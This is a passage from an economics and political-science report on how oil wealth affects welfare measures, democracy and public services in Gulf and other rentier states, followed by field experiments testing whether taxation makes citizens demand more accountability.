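Jones and Klenow include Gulf states in their sample of 152 countries but don't discuss any of them in detail. Bannister and Mourmouras (2017), two economists at the International Monetary Fund, look more closely at Saudi Arabia in *Welfare vs. Income Convergence and Environmental Externalities*. They applied the same formula to newer data and compared 2007 with 2014. Saudi income per person grew by 4.72 percent a year, while welfare grew by 7.84 percent. Over the seven years, welfare rose by roughly 70 percent and income by less than 40 percent. Of the 21 countries whose growth they list individually, only Laos did better.

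The extra 3.12 points a year came mainly from a rising share of consumption in income, which contributed 2.61. Longer lives added 0.70 and lower inequality 0.11, while longer working hours subtracted 0.29. Judging by the timing, the large benefits that the Saudi government announced in 2011, during the Arab Spring, may have contributed to the rise in consumption. However, Bannister and Mourmouras do not mention the 2011 spending, and a comparison of two years cannot show what happened in between.

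If the inference is right, one of the fastest improvements in welfare recorded anywhere came from a frightened government's attempt to keep its people quiet. The improvement was still real for people who received a housing loan or a higher salary. Freedom House's latest entry on Saudi Arabia, as summarized by the advocacy group Sanad, describes similar public spending, funded by oil, as something the authorities rely on to maintain political control, along with extensive surveillance and the criminalization of dissent. The money can raise living standards and weaken opposition at the same time, and each index records one of these effects.

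Consumption figures may also overstate welfare where governments share oil money through public jobs. Both teams of economists count government services as consumption, and national accountants usually value those services at the cost of providing them, which is mostly salaries. If a ruler gives a citizen 20 in cash and she spends it, consumption rises by 20. If he pays her 20 for a government job in which she does nothing useful, she still spends 20, but the accounts also record 20 of government services. Measured consumption rises by 40, although she is no better off than with the cash. Many public employees do valuable work, so the size of the distortion depends on how many do not.

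A different problem arises when a country pays for its consumption by running down its oil. Bannister and Mourmouras test for this with adjusted net savings, which start from national saving, add spending on education, and subtract the depletion of energy, minerals and forests. When the result is negative, they subtract the shortfall from consumption. Oman's shortfall in 2012 equalled 26 percent of its consumption, which lowers its welfare score by about a quarter. So a good part of Omani comfort that year could not have lasted at that rate of saving, even under a ruler who kept every promise. The adjustment can only lower scores, so a country like Norway gets no credit for saving more than it needs to.

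### How much voice would have to be worth

South Korea's welfare score in 2007 was 45.2 and Singapore's was 56.7. Omitting voice makes this order wrong only if South Korea's additional voice is worth at least the 11.5-point gap, or about 20 percent of Singapore's score. A person would have to prefer life in Singapore with South Korean political rights and a fifth less consumption to life there with its present rights and consumption.

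Today's political rights scores give a rough idea of how demanding this is. South Korea has 33 points and Singapore 19. If 14 points are worth 20 percent of consumption, and every point is worth the same proportion, the whole 40-point scale is worth almost half of a person's consumption. Some people would give up that much to move from a country like Saudi Arabia to one like Norway, but it is far from obvious that most would, or that Singaporeans and South Koreans would give up the same share. Jones and Klenow judge every country by a single set of preferences, and assigning voice the same value everywhere would do so too.

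The break-even value also changes quickly. In an earlier version of their paper, Jones and Klenow estimated welfare for the year 2000 at 39.1 in Singapore and 29.2 in South Korea, which implies a break-even value of 25 percent. Bannister and Mourmouras found that welfare grew by 3.72 percent a year in South Korea and 1.33 percent in Singapore between 2007 and 2014. Applying those rates to the 2007 scores leaves a gap of only about 6 percent by 2014. At that value, the full political rights scale would need to be worth only about a sixth of consumption, which makes the claim of a misranking much easier to believe. South Korea's economic catch-up is enough to explain this change, even if South Koreans valued voice no more in 2014 than in 2007.

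Voice can therefore change the order only of countries whose welfare scores are already fairly close. Income and consumption-equivalent welfare have a correlation of 0.96 across the 152 countries in 2007, mainly because the richest countries have many times the income of the poorest. No plausible value of voice would lift a poor democracy above Singapore. Even a modest value could change which of two rich countries ranks higher, or which of two neighbors at a similar level of development.

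Economists have already added other missing factors to the formula. Bannister and Mourmouras include greenhouse gas emissions by deducting $30 of damage per ton from the emitting country's consumption. Bolivia, which has high emissions from deforestation, falls from 5.9 percent of the American level to 0.9 percent. *Air quality in welfare accounting*, a later extension of the Jones–Klenow measure, finds that leaving out the environment can make a country's relative welfare look substantially too high or too low. Voice could be added in the same way, as a fifth term. Climate economists have spent decades estimating the damage from a ton of carbon, but a price for the right to vote governments out would have to come from the choices and survey answers of people who have lived with and without it.

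### What a revocable benefit is worth

Like annual income, the formula doesn't measure whether a benefit is secure. In the version for 152 countries, Jones and Klenow assume that people keep consuming the current amount for the rest of their lives.

A simple calculation shows how large the error could be. Suppose a transfer of 20 is paid at the end of each year, and future payments are discounted at 2 percent a year. If the transfer is certain to continue forever, it is worth 20/0.02 = 1,000 today. If there is a 5 percent chance after each payment that it stops permanently, it is worth 20/(0.02 + 0.05), or about 286. The ruler would have to pay 70 a year on the insecure terms to match the value of a secure 20, yet the recipient's recorded income would be three and a half times as high.

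These numbers depend heavily on the assumed cancellation risk and discount rate. With a 1 percent risk, the insecure transfer is worth 667, so citizens lose much less under a mostly reliable ruler. With a 5 percent discount rate and the original 5 percent risk, the secure transfer is worth 400 and the insecure one 200. The loss is smaller here because people who care less about the distant future also care less about losing income then. The calculation leaves out the distress of a sudden fall in income, which would make the insecure transfer worth even less. It also assumes that a canceled transfer is gone forever, though rulers sometimes restore benefits when they need support.

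The same method applies to whole countries. Suppose South Korea's 2007 welfare of 45.2 were safe and Singapore's 56.7 were at risk of permanently falling by half. At a discount rate of 2 percent, a yearly risk of about 1.4 percent would cancel Singapore's lead. There is no particular reason to think Singapore faced such a risk, and democracies have crises too. But a risk this small would be very hard to detect in a few decades of calm. It affects the ranking as much as valuing voice at a fifth of consumption does.

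### Missing data and misleading averages

Some of the differences between these countries are smaller than the likely errors in the figures. Norway's score was 81.0 for 2007 in Jones and Klenow's work and 111.7 for 2012 in Bannister and Mourmouras's. The second set of figures implies that Norwegian income rose from 113 to about 162 percent of the American level in five years. Norway cannot have grown that much faster than the United States, so the change probably comes mostly from a newer edition of the Penn World Table, the international database both teams used. It is therefore safer to compare countries within one edition than to track a country's score across editions.

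Inequality is the weakest component. Jones and Klenow had direct figures on consumption inequality for 68 of the 152 countries and inferred it from income inequality for another 49. They gave the remaining 35, including Singapore, the American value, so inequality neither raised nor lowered their scores. Singapore's welfare would fall to South Korea's only if its inequality were about 0.94 on their scale, higher than Chile's 0.91 and far above the American 0.66. The missing figure therefore probably doesn't affect which of the two countries ranks higher, but it could easily change the gap between them.

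Even available figures can conflict. Inequality lowers China's welfare by about 14 percent compared with the United States according to the international data, but raises it by about 5 percent according to Jones and Klenow's own analysis of a Chinese household survey. Across 13 countries, their estimates from the two kinds of data differ by an average of 6.7 percent, about the same as the break-even value of voice between Singapore and South Korea in 2014.

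Governments produce their own income figures, and a government that relies on performance for its legitimacy has a motive to exaggerate them. If a country reported growth of 6.5 percent a year for 20 years when actual growth was 5.5 percent, it would overstate its final income by about 21 percent, roughly the gap between Singapore and South Korea in 2007. Oil exporters have less room to exaggerate in their main industry because the countries that buy the oil also keep records.

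In the Gulf, the most serious problem is that the indices average nationals and migrants together. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* describes noncitizens as the overwhelming share of the population. Jones and Klenow's imaginary person could be born as anyone who lives in a country, so in the Emirates he would probably be a foreign worker. A score built this way is weak evidence about whether comfort compensates citizens for having no voice, because it mostly reflects the lives of people who have neither citizenship nor a citizen's comforts. Averages for Saudi Arabia are less misleading because citizens are still a majority there.

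The invented state from the beginning of the report shows how much missing inequality data can distort such a state's welfare score. Its 15 nationals receive 200,000 each and its 85 migrants 20,000 each, for an average of 47,000. Someone with the preferences Jones and Klenow assume, and an equal chance of becoming any of the 100 residents, would accept a guaranteed 28,000 instead. If statisticians had no inequality figure for this state and used the American one, they would overstate its welfare score by about a third.

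Migrants themselves may gain more than the formula measures. Many send part of their pay to their families, who spend it in another country. Jones and Klenow say in their appendix that they leave out altruism, including concern for one's family. A worker who earns 20,000 and sends home 10,000 therefore appears to live on 10,000, and any benefit to his children adds nothing to the score of the country where he earned the money.

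## Cross-country statistics on oil, voice and public welfare

The rich Gulf states have high incomes and low scores for political rights, but they also share a region, a religion and a history of monarchy, any of which might explain why their citizens have so little say. Since 2001 political scientists have used data from most of the world's countries to separate the effect of oil from these other causes. They disagree about how large the effect is and when it began. Fewer researchers have asked when rulers with oil money spend it on their citizens.

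### A global test of oil and democracy

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested the claim that oil hinders democracy on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Until then, the claim had rested mostly on case studies of the Middle East. Ross scored each government from 0 (a perfect autocracy) to 10 (a full democracy) and measured oil by the value of fuel exports as a share of GDP. He tested whether that share predicted a country's score five years later, holding constant the country's earlier score, its income per person, the Muslim share of its population and whether it was one of the long-industrialized democracies.

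The score was about 0.035 points lower for every additional percentage point of GDP in fuel exports. On that estimate, oil lowered the scores of Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, whose fuel exports were worth about 45 percent of GDP, by roughly 1.5 points each. Metals and ores had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits rentier theory, since farming generates little rent and employs many people.

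Oil also makes a country richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic, so the higher income offsets part of the loss. Suppose a country of 20 million people with an income of $1,720 per person starts to export $10 billion of oil a year. Fuel exports rise from nothing to 22.5 percent of GDP, which lowers its democracy score by 0.78 points. Income rises to $2,220 per person, which adds back 0.24, for a net loss of 0.54. Ross puts the net loss at 0.93 points for a country that starts at $800 per person and at 0.16 for one that starts at $8,000.

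His results for the Gulf are less clear. When he added a variable for the seven countries of the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 percent, though it remained statistically significant. Being on the peninsula was associated with a score 3.7 points lower, while Kuwait's oil exports now accounted for only about 0.6 points. Something about the peninsula other than oil may therefore explain most of its autocracy. But all seven countries export oil, so it is hard to separate the effects of oil and location.

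### Taxes, spending, soldiers and jobs

Ross considered three ways oil might have this effect. Governments might keep taxes low and spend freely, so that people make fewer demands (the rentier effect). They might spend oil money on soldiers and police (the repression effect). Or oil-based growth might fail to move people into the skilled industrial and service jobs that give them bargaining power (the modernization effect).

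To test each explanation, he added a measure of it to the calculation and checked how far the estimate for oil shrank. If oil hindered democracy only by letting governments avoid collecting taxes, for example, the estimate should fall to about zero once the calculation includes taxes. The estimate shrank by 17 percent when he added the share of revenue from personal and corporate taxes, by 7 percent when he added government consumption, and by 6 percent when he added military spending. Most of the association between oil and autocracy remained unexplained.

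The tax result was also short-lived. Countries that relied more on taxes had higher democracy scores a year later, but the link weakened and lost statistical significance when Ross looked two or three years ahead. He concluded that people respond to a tax increase right away or not at all. John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist whom he quotes, doubted that taxes had led to demands for democracy in the region, because heavy taxes there had produced revolts instead.

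The evidence for the modernization effect was weaker still. Industrial employment predicted democracy, but Ross had job figures for only 76 countries, and among them oil had no significant effect on democracy for industrial employment to explain. Schooling, life expectancy and urbanization did not predict democracy once he held income constant. He calls all of these tests suggestive, partly because the countries with good data were richer and more democratic than the rest.

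### Comparing countries with their own past

Oil states may differ from other countries in ways that no list of control variables captures. A common remedy, called country fixed effects, subtracts each country's average from its figures so that the calculation uses only changes within countries. Ross reports in a note that oil had no significant effect when he did this.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) focused on this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* Using data covering 1800 to 2006, they compared countries with their own pasts to see whether they became less democratic as they relied more on natural resources. They found no systematic tendency to do so. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries individually and concluded that 45 had either benefited politically or been unaffected, while the other eight might have suffered.

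*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) points out a flaw in that count. Suppose oil states rise from 2 to 4 on a ten-point democracy scale while other countries rise from 2 to 7. Every oil state has become more democratic, but on average they have gained three points less than the others. In the actual data, most of the 53 countries did become more democratic, but they made much less progress than countries without oil. A monarchy that had no elections before oil and has none today also looks unaffected when compared with its own past, even if it would have held elections by now without the oil.

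Unlike the count, Haber and Menaldo's statistical models account for worldwide trends, so Andersen and Ross had to explain why the models also showed no harmful effect of oil on democracy.

### The nationalizations of the 1970s

Their explanation is that for most of the period since 1800, governments did not receive the money. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person a year, in 2007 dollars, until Mexico did so in 1918. Only four countries had passed that mark by 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Even where oil was plentiful, a few Western companies controlled production and shipping and kept most of the rent. Governments in the developing world took over the industry in a wave of nationalizations that peaked between 1973 and 1976, and those that did not seize it negotiated better terms.

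Andersen and Ross therefore reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's own data in separate periods. Between 1940 and 1980, countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. Between 1980 and 2002, the countries with less oil became democratic more than twice as often, and five times as often when the threshold was $500. The effect after 1980 also appeared when Andersen and Ross compared each country with its own past, and it held for any starting year from 1982 to 1990.

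Differences of this size add up over time. Suppose a dictatorship without oil has a 3 percent chance of becoming democratic each year. Its chance over 20 years is about 46 percent. If oil halves the yearly chance, the 20-year chance falls to 26 percent. If oil cuts the yearly chance to a fifth, the 20-year chance falls to 11 percent. The starting numbers are invented, but they show how oil can keep citizens without a vote for a generation while making little difference in any single year.

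The timing fits rentier theory well, because the effect appears when governments begin to collect the rent instead of companies. However, democracy also spread through Latin America, Eastern Europe and parts of Africa in the 1980s and early 1990s. If the Middle East did not democratize then for regional reasons unrelated to oil, oil states would still have fallen behind other countries at about the same time. Andersen and Ross illustrate the divergence with 11 countries that were significant oil producers in 1960 and remained so. Six are on the Persian Gulf, and two others are the United States and Canada, which had little room to become more democratic. Their regressions include more countries and adjust for worldwide trends, but that adjustment does not remove the effect of a cause specific to one region.

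### Oil dependence and oil wealth per person

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure oil. Ross's early measure, fuel exports as a share of GDP, captures how much an economy depends on oil. Nigeria and Kuwait both scored around 45 percent on it, although Kuwait had far more oil income per person. Andersen and Ross instead use the value of oil and gas production per person.

Two invented countries show the difference. Each exports $1,000 of oil per person, but one earns another $1,000 per person from the rest of its economy and the other earns $19,000. Fuel exports make up 50 percent of GDP in the first and 5 percent in the second, although a ruler could hand out the same amount of oil money per person in both. Dependence can also result from bad government. If a dictator ruins the second country's farms and factories until they earn only $1,000 per person, its dependence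 rises from 5 to 50 percent even though its oil exports stay the same. A researcher who found that dependent countries are badly governed might therefore wrongly conclude that dependence caused the bad government.

Oil wealth per person is a better measure of what a ruler can offer, but it is not random either. Geology determines where the oil is, but governments influence who looks for it, how fast companies pump it and who gets the revenue. A ruler who needs cash to fight off rivals may sell drilling rights that a secure government would keep. The nationalizations raise the same doubt, because a government determined to concentrate power may be more likely to seize an oil industry. In both cases, oil revenue and autocracy could rise together because of the ruler's situation or ambitions.

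### Oil in countries that are already democratic

Most of these findings concern dictatorships that stay dictatorships, so they do not imply that oil would turn a democracy into a dictatorship. In *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, Caselli and Tesei (2011) found that sudden gains in resource income had no effect on the political system in democracies. Ross likewise observes that large oil discoveries did no discernible harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States, though he thinks they may destabilize it in poorer countries.

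The rich democracies had strong institutions before they had much oil, but they also continued to need their citizens' work. Norway's fuel exports were worth about 13 percent of GDP in 1995, compared with 46 percent in Kuwait. The Norwegian government still had a large working economy to tax, so its citizens kept most of their economic leverage. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a great deal of rent, but it is much weaker evidence that democracy would survive if rent replaced wages altogether.

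### Whether oil money reaches the public

Oil may both deny people a voice and improve their lives. In *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), Eibl and Hertog report that most earlier statistical studies link resource rents to worse health and education. But most of those studies compare oil states with other countries at the same level of income. For example, a state with an income of $20,000 per person, $12,000 of it from oil, may have worse schools than a country that earns $20,000 per person from industry, but without oil it might have had only $8,000 per person to spend. The few studies that avoid this comparison find that resources improve human development.

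Comparing an oil state with the poorer country it would have been without oil shows whether oil has helped its people, while comparing it with equally rich countries shows whether its income overstates how well they live. The studies that Eibl and Hertog criticize are useful for the second question, as evidence that ranking countries by income places oil states too high on welfare. They suggest that oil states tend to have worse health and schooling than their incomes would predict, as Kuwait does on the Human Development Index.

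Averages also hide large differences among oil states. Eibl and Hertog begin by contrasting Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar rents per person. Child mortality in Oman fell by 94 percent between 1971 and 2010, to 9 per thousand live births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell by 59 percent, to 109.

The comparison is rougher than it looks. Child mortality normally covers deaths before the age of five, while infant mortality covers only those in the first year. If both labels are right, the gap between the two countries in 2010 was even wider than the difference between the figures, because Equatorial Guinea's figure leaves out deaths between the ages of one and five. But Equatorial Guinea became a major oil producer only in the 1990s, so for more than half of those 39 years its government did not have the money that Oman's had. The figures still show that rents of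 $8,000 per person do not guarantee decent health care, but they exaggerate how differently the two rulers used the same wealth.

### Oman's change of ruler

Eibl and Hertog assume that rulers with oil would rather keep the money. They argue that rulers spend it on the public when they face "center-seeking subversion", an organized movement with mass support that wants to take over the central government. Schools and clinics can win people away from such a movement, and an oil-rich ruler can pay for them without taxing his allies or cutting the army. He prefers this to elections because he gives up little income and keeps full control. Eibl and Hertog do not expect separatist threats to have the same effect, because separatists want to leave the state and are harder to win over with public services.

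They developed the theory from British diplomatic records on Oman. After oil was discovered in the mid-1960s, Sultan Said bin Taimur refused to share the proceeds. He believed that schooling bred rebellion, and told British diplomats that Britain had lost India by educating its people. His 1968 budget gave 75 percent of spending to defense, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. Leftist rebels had been fighting in the southern region of Dhofar since 1965, largely over the country's poverty. In 1968 they became openly Marxist and declared that they wanted to liberate all of Oman. A second group began organizing in the north the following year.

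In July 1970 Qaboos deposed his father, the sultan, with British support. Within days he ordered schools, health facilities and water supplies. The number of schoolchildren rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Total government spending more than doubled in 1971 and grew by another 70 percent in 1972. Qaboos could pay for both schools and soldiers. Even in 1975, defense and security took 45 percent of a much larger budget.

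The records support the claim that fear of revolution drove the spending, since both Qaboos and the British described development as a way to prevent one. But the threat did not change Sultan Said's mind, so his heir Qaboos, who already favored development, replaced him with British help. How generous an oil state becomes may therefore depend on whether anyone can remove a ruler who misjudges the danger. Eibl and Hertog acknowledge that British influence and family rivalry make Oman a special case, but they cite similar responses to subversion in other Arabian monarchies, including some without a colonial presence or a palace coup.

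### Threats of revolt and public services

To test the theory more widely, Eibl and Hertog used expert ratings of how serious a threat anti-system movements posed in each country and year from 1950 onward. They counted a country as oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 of oil rent per person. To estimate how each threatened country would have developed without the threat, they identified trends shared by unthreatened countries, measured how closely the threatened country had followed them beforehand, and projected them forward. The estimated effect of the threat is the difference between what happened and this projection. The table gives average effects over the following 15 years. On the access scales, 0 means that at least three-quarters of people lack good basic care or schooling, and 4 means that fewer than 5 percent do.

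| Type of threat and country | Secondary enrollment (percentage points) | Access to education (0–4) | Access to health care (0–4) | Threatened countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center-seeking, oil-rich | +15.0 | +0.22 | +0.25 | 9–16 |
| Center-seeking, oil-poor | −0.5 | −0.09 | −0.01 | 13–16 |
| Separatist, oil-rich | +0.4 | +0.36 | +0.06 | 4–5 |
| Separatist, oil-poor | −5.5 | −0.12 | +0.05 | 6–7 |

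Only oil-rich countries with a center-seeking threat had statistically significant gains on all three measures. Their gain in secondary enrollment was large, but their gains in access were about a sixteenth of the scale. In oil-rich countries with a separatist threat, only the gain in access to education was significant. Primary enrollment also rose, by 9.7 points, but Eibl and Hertog trust that result less because they had data on few countries and many were already close to full enrollment.

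The evidence for a difference between center-seeking and separatist threats is weaker. Access to education improved more after separatist threats in oil-rich countries, though only five countries had them. Eibl and Hertog also ran an analysis that treats oil rent as a matter of degree. Its estimates imply that, at Oman's level of rent, secondary enrollment rises by about 8 points after a center-seeking threat and about 9 after a separatist one. If that is right, rulers respond to serious threats in general, and the rebels' aims matter less than they do in the theory. Among center-seeking movements, Eibl and Hertog found the effect only for leftist ones, which usually demand redistribution. They had too few religious and fascist movements to draw a firm conclusion about those.

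Small numbers limit all of these results. The 15-point gain rests on nine countries, and its narrow margin of error doesn't account for other traits those countries may have shared. Every oil monarchy in Arabia eventually faced subversion, so there is no unthreatened one to compare with Oman. The projections also draw on untreated countries with and without oil, and some threats began shortly before the oil money arrived. Eibl and Hertog adjust for oil rents, but a country that faced rebels and gained oil wealth within a few years might have spent the money on schools even without the rebels.

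Threats are not random either. Omanis joined the rebellion partly because the country had so few schools and clinics, and a country that starts with almost none can expand them quickly. Eibl and Hertog compared trends before the threats began and tested false starting dates two years early, and they found no sign in either check that the improvement came before the threat. The checks cannot rule out that the improvement was due to a new ruler who took power around the time the threat began. The design also leaves open whether oil rulers who face no threat provide less than rulers without oil, as theories of neglect predict.

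Physical repression increased after every type of threat, in countries with and without oil. Oil-rich rulers appear to have combined schooling with physical repression, which fits the view that real dictatorships both pay and repress. A credible threat of revolt seems to have brought people better services but no say in government.

Oman also provides some evidence on whether such benefits last. The army had defeated the Dhofar rebels by 1976 and leftist movements had virtually disappeared by the end of the decade, but the government kept providing generous services. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare programs are hard to reverse once people rely on them, because cuts would give the opposition a cause to organize around. If that is why Oman kept its services, its ruler still had reason to fear a revolt, so the case does not show what a ruler would do without that fear.

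## Experiments on taxes, windfalls and demands on government

Rentier theory holds that people who pay taxes demand more of their government than people whose government is funded by windfalls. Windfalls are revenue that doesn't come from citizens' earnings, such as oil revenue, foreign aid or, for a local government, transfers from the capital. Country-level data cannot easily isolate this effect, so researchers have tested the claim on individuals, usually by choosing at random who pays a tax or hears about one.

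### A small tax in Indonesia

One of the first of these experiments took place in 2010 with 1,863 residents of Blora, a poor farming district on Java with oil and gas. Paler reports on it in *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), and her dissertation, *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (2012), describes an earlier version of the analysis in more detail.

Canvassers visited people at home in the months before a local election and paid them for two hours of their time. In the tax group, each person received 14,000 rupiah, about $1.40. The canvasser took back 4,000 as a tax, put it on a board that represented the district budget, and added 6,000 from other sources. In the windfall group, each person received 10,000 and paid no tax. The canvasser put a separate 10,000 on the board and explained that 8,000 of it came from central government transfers, natural resources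 and other windfalls. In both groups, each person kept 10,000 rupiah and the board held 10,000.

Half of each group then learned how the district had spent its money. Only about 30 percent of the budget had gone to programs and services for citizens, while people had guessed about 55 percent on average.

In the tax group, 81 percent wanted to learn more about how the district spent its budget, compared with 76 percent in the windfall group. The tax did not make people significantly more willing to contact an official or join a demonstration. Paler also handed out postcards on which people could tell the district government either that they were satisfied or that it should do better. Just under 80 percent of each group returned the card, using a mailbox about ten minutes' walk away.

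The tax affected what people said on the cards only if they had not heard the spending figures. Paler scored each person 1 for asking the government to do better, −1 for expressing satisfaction and 0 for not returning the card. Among people who had not heard the figures, the tax raised the average score from 0.71 to 0.77. Among people who had, the average was 0.78 without the tax and 0.75 with it, which is not a significant difference. Telling untaxed people how little of the budget was spent on them raised their score about as much as taxing them did.

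Of Paler's eight main measures of political action, only willingness to learn about the budget rose clearly in the sample as a whole, which is less than one would expect from rentier theory. A team reanalyzed the data from her paper, *Keeping the Public Purse*, in 2022 and reproduced seven of the eight claims it checked, according to FORRT's database of replication attempts. This supports her calculations, but it doesn't show that new participants would behave the same way.

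### Punishing leaders in Uganda

In *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability*, Martin (2016) used a game between a "Citizen" and a "Leader" to measure how much people in Kampala expected back from someone who controlled public money. In the tax version, the Citizen received 1,000 shillings (about $0.40) and lost 500 of it to a tax, which Martin doubled and gave to the Leader. In the grant version, the Citizen received only 500 and the Leader got 1,000 from outside. In both versions, the Leader then divided the 1,000 between the two of them, and the Citizen could pay 100 to take 400 away from the Leader. Nobody received the 400, and players changed partners every round, so punishing a Leader could only cost the Citizen money.

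On average, untaxed Citizens were willing to punish a Leader who gave them less than 408 shillings. For taxed Citizens the threshold was 460, or 13 percent higher. The tax raised the threshold by 30 percent among wage-earning men aged 20 or older, the group with the most experience of paying tax, and made almost no difference among teenagers. The main comparison used 296 Citizens.

Martin explains the result by loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. If the Leader hands over 400 shillings, a taxed and an untaxed Citizen both end up with 900, but the untaxed one has gained 400 on the 500 she started with, while the taxed one is 100 short of the 1,000 she had earned. Another explanation is that people hold tax money to a stricter moral standard, whoever paid it. To test this, Martin had 649 other people watch a Citizen and a Leader and decide whether to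 punish the Leader at their own expense. The observers' thresholds differed by only about 3 shillings between the taxed and untaxed versions, so people seem to have become more demanding only when the money had been their own.

Martin also surveyed people in nine Ugandan districts about pairs of imaginary corrupt officials, asking which they would rather see punished. Respondents chose officials who had stolen taxes 62 percent of the time and officials who had stolen foreign donors' money 42 percent of the time. They had to pick one official from each pair, so the gap shows which theft they thought was worse, but not whether they would have tolerated the other. Donor money may also be a poor stand-in for oil revenue. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign aid, oil revenues, and political accountability*, note that some scholars expect aid to do less harm because donors monitor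 it.

Events in Uganda fit the same pattern. In 2012 investigators found that almost $20 million of aid had disappeared from accounts in the prime minister's office, and Martin found no press reports of protests over it. The same year, the town of Lira stopped collecting rubbish from a market where vendors paid fees to the council. The vendors dumped the rubbish in front of city hall, and collection quickly resumed. But the vendors were also losing customers and knew whom to blame, so they might have protested even if they had paid nothing.

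A government can also respond to such demands by abolishing the tax. Until 2006 Uganda collected a graduated tax from all adult men and could jail those who did not pay. It abolished the tax after the opposition rallied people against it, and according to Martin, local observers commonly believe that people became less engaged with government as a result. Few poor governments can afford to do this often, but a ruler with enough oil revenue can do without the tax permanently.

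### A real tax in Congo

The experiments in Blora and Kampala used money that people had only just received. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied a real property tax in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The authorities randomly chose which of 356 neighborhoods to include in a 2016 collection campaign. The campaign was the first time the state had registered most residents or asked them for a formal tax.

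The share who paid was 11.6 percent in the taxed neighborhoods and 0.1 percent in the others. Weigel measured political participation by attendance at government town hall meetings and the submission of evaluations of the government. Participation rose by about 5 percentage points, or 31 percent, which implies an increase from roughly 16 to 21 percent. Participating cost the average resident about a day's household income. This is the best evidence that taxation raises demands, because both the tax and the cost of participating were real.

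The tax campaign is weaker evidence that paying the tax led people to participate. If the campaign had changed only the behavior of people who paid because of it, more than 40 percent of them would have had to start participating. More likely, many residents who never paid responded to the attempt to collect. People in taxed neighborhoods also came to believe that the provincial government had more revenue, lost less of it and had a greater responsibility to provide public services. The campaign may have persuaded them that the government was now worth complaining to. Kuwaitis or Qataris would probably learn much less from a new tax, since they already know that their governments are rich and provide services.

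The effect may also have depended on the tax being new. ICTD, a research center on taxation and development, cautions that the campaign cannot show whether participation falls again once people get used to tax collectors.

### No difference in Ghana and Uganda

In *On Revenues and Accountability*, de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2018) found no such effect in a larger test. They told nationally representative samples in Ghana and Uganda about money that would soon be available for public spending. The amount was always the same, but they attributed it at random to taxes, oil or aid, or said it would go to a nongovernmental organization (NGO) instead of the government. Participants could then sign an anti-corruption petition, send text messages in support of one, or donate to groups that campaign for better government.

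More than half of participants signed the petition and roughly half donated. People who had heard about taxes were no more likely to act than people who had heard about oil or aid, even among those who paid taxes themselves. A version of the paper was published the following year as *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019). Participants were evidently paying attention, because their responses depended on who would handle the money. They expected more benefit from money that went to an NGO and were more willing to take action over it, especially in Uganda.

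Unlike participants in the other experiments, those in Ghana and Uganda lost no money. If people become demanding because losing money hurts, merely hearing about taxes should have little effect. As a related explanation, De la Cuesta and colleagues suggest that people may not notice how much tax they pay, because most tax revenue in these countries comes from value-added tax, which shops include in their prices. They also suggest that people already regard oil and aid money as their own.

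### Ownership without payment

In all four experiments, most of the demand for better government existed without the tax. The table shows this for one or two measures from each experiment. The figures for Congo are calculated from the size of the increase.

| Experiment | Measure | Without the tax | With the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paler, Indonesia | Wanted to learn more about the budget | 76% | 81% |
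| Paler, Indonesia | Returned the postcard | 79% | 78% |
| Martin, Uganda | Smallest acceptable share of the Leader's money | 41% | 46% |
| Weigel, Congo | Attended a meeting or submitted an evaluation | about 16% | about 21% |
| De la Cuesta and colleagues, Ghana and Uganda | Donated to groups for better government | about half | about half |

Politeness probably inflates some of these numbers, since people may feel they should say yes when a canvasser asks whether they would like to learn about the budget. But politeness does not easily explain why untaxed players in Kampala gave up money to punish a stranger, or why residents of Kananga spent a day's income to take part.

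Answers to Paler's survey suggest that ownership matters more than payment. After hearing that 80 percent of the budget came from windfalls, 77 percent of the windfall group still said that the money belonged to the citizens of Blora, not the district government. In the tax group, 80 percent said so. People in the tax group were also more likely to say that the budget was relevant to their daily lives. Paler used questions about gambling to test whether they felt the 4,000 rupiah tax as a loss, and found little sign that they did. Their idea of where the budget came from had clearly changed. They thought taxpayers supplied 38 percent of it, while the windfall group thought taxpayers supplied 10 percent. However, the canvassers collected the tax and described its share of the budget in the same visit, so the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects.

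Martin's results point toward loss aversion but are also compatible with ownership. Her observers had neither lost the money nor had any claim to it, so both explanations predict they would treat the two versions alike. To separate the explanations, researchers need to change people's sense of ownership without taking anything from them. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues did this in *Owning It*, using laboratory games in Uganda and Ghana and a national survey experiment in Uganda. People who felt more strongly that public money was theirs put more pressure on leaders. Simple interventions could strengthen this feeling about oil and aid money, and people then demanded as much of leaders as they did over taxes.

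Together, these findings explain most of the apparent conflict. A tax makes people demand more from government if it makes them feel that public money is theirs. It has little effect where they already feel that way or do not notice the tax. Loss aversion may add to their demands when the money is taken directly from them, as it was in Kampala.

If this is right, citizens of an oil state could keep making demands on their government without paying any tax, as long as they regard the oil as theirs. A government could encourage that view, as Alaska arguably does by paying residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. It could also discourage that view by presenting payments as favors from the ruler, since people who see a payment as a gift may feel less entitled to ask what happened to the rest of the money.

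### How officials treat windfalls

Rentier theory also implies that officials treat taxes and windfalls differently. De la Cuesta and colleagues surveyed more than 500 members of parliament in Ghana and Uganda. Like the public, the members saw little difference between taxes, oil and aid, including in how likely each was to benefit citizens. They may have given answers they thought sounded respectable, so evidence on what officials do with money is more useful.

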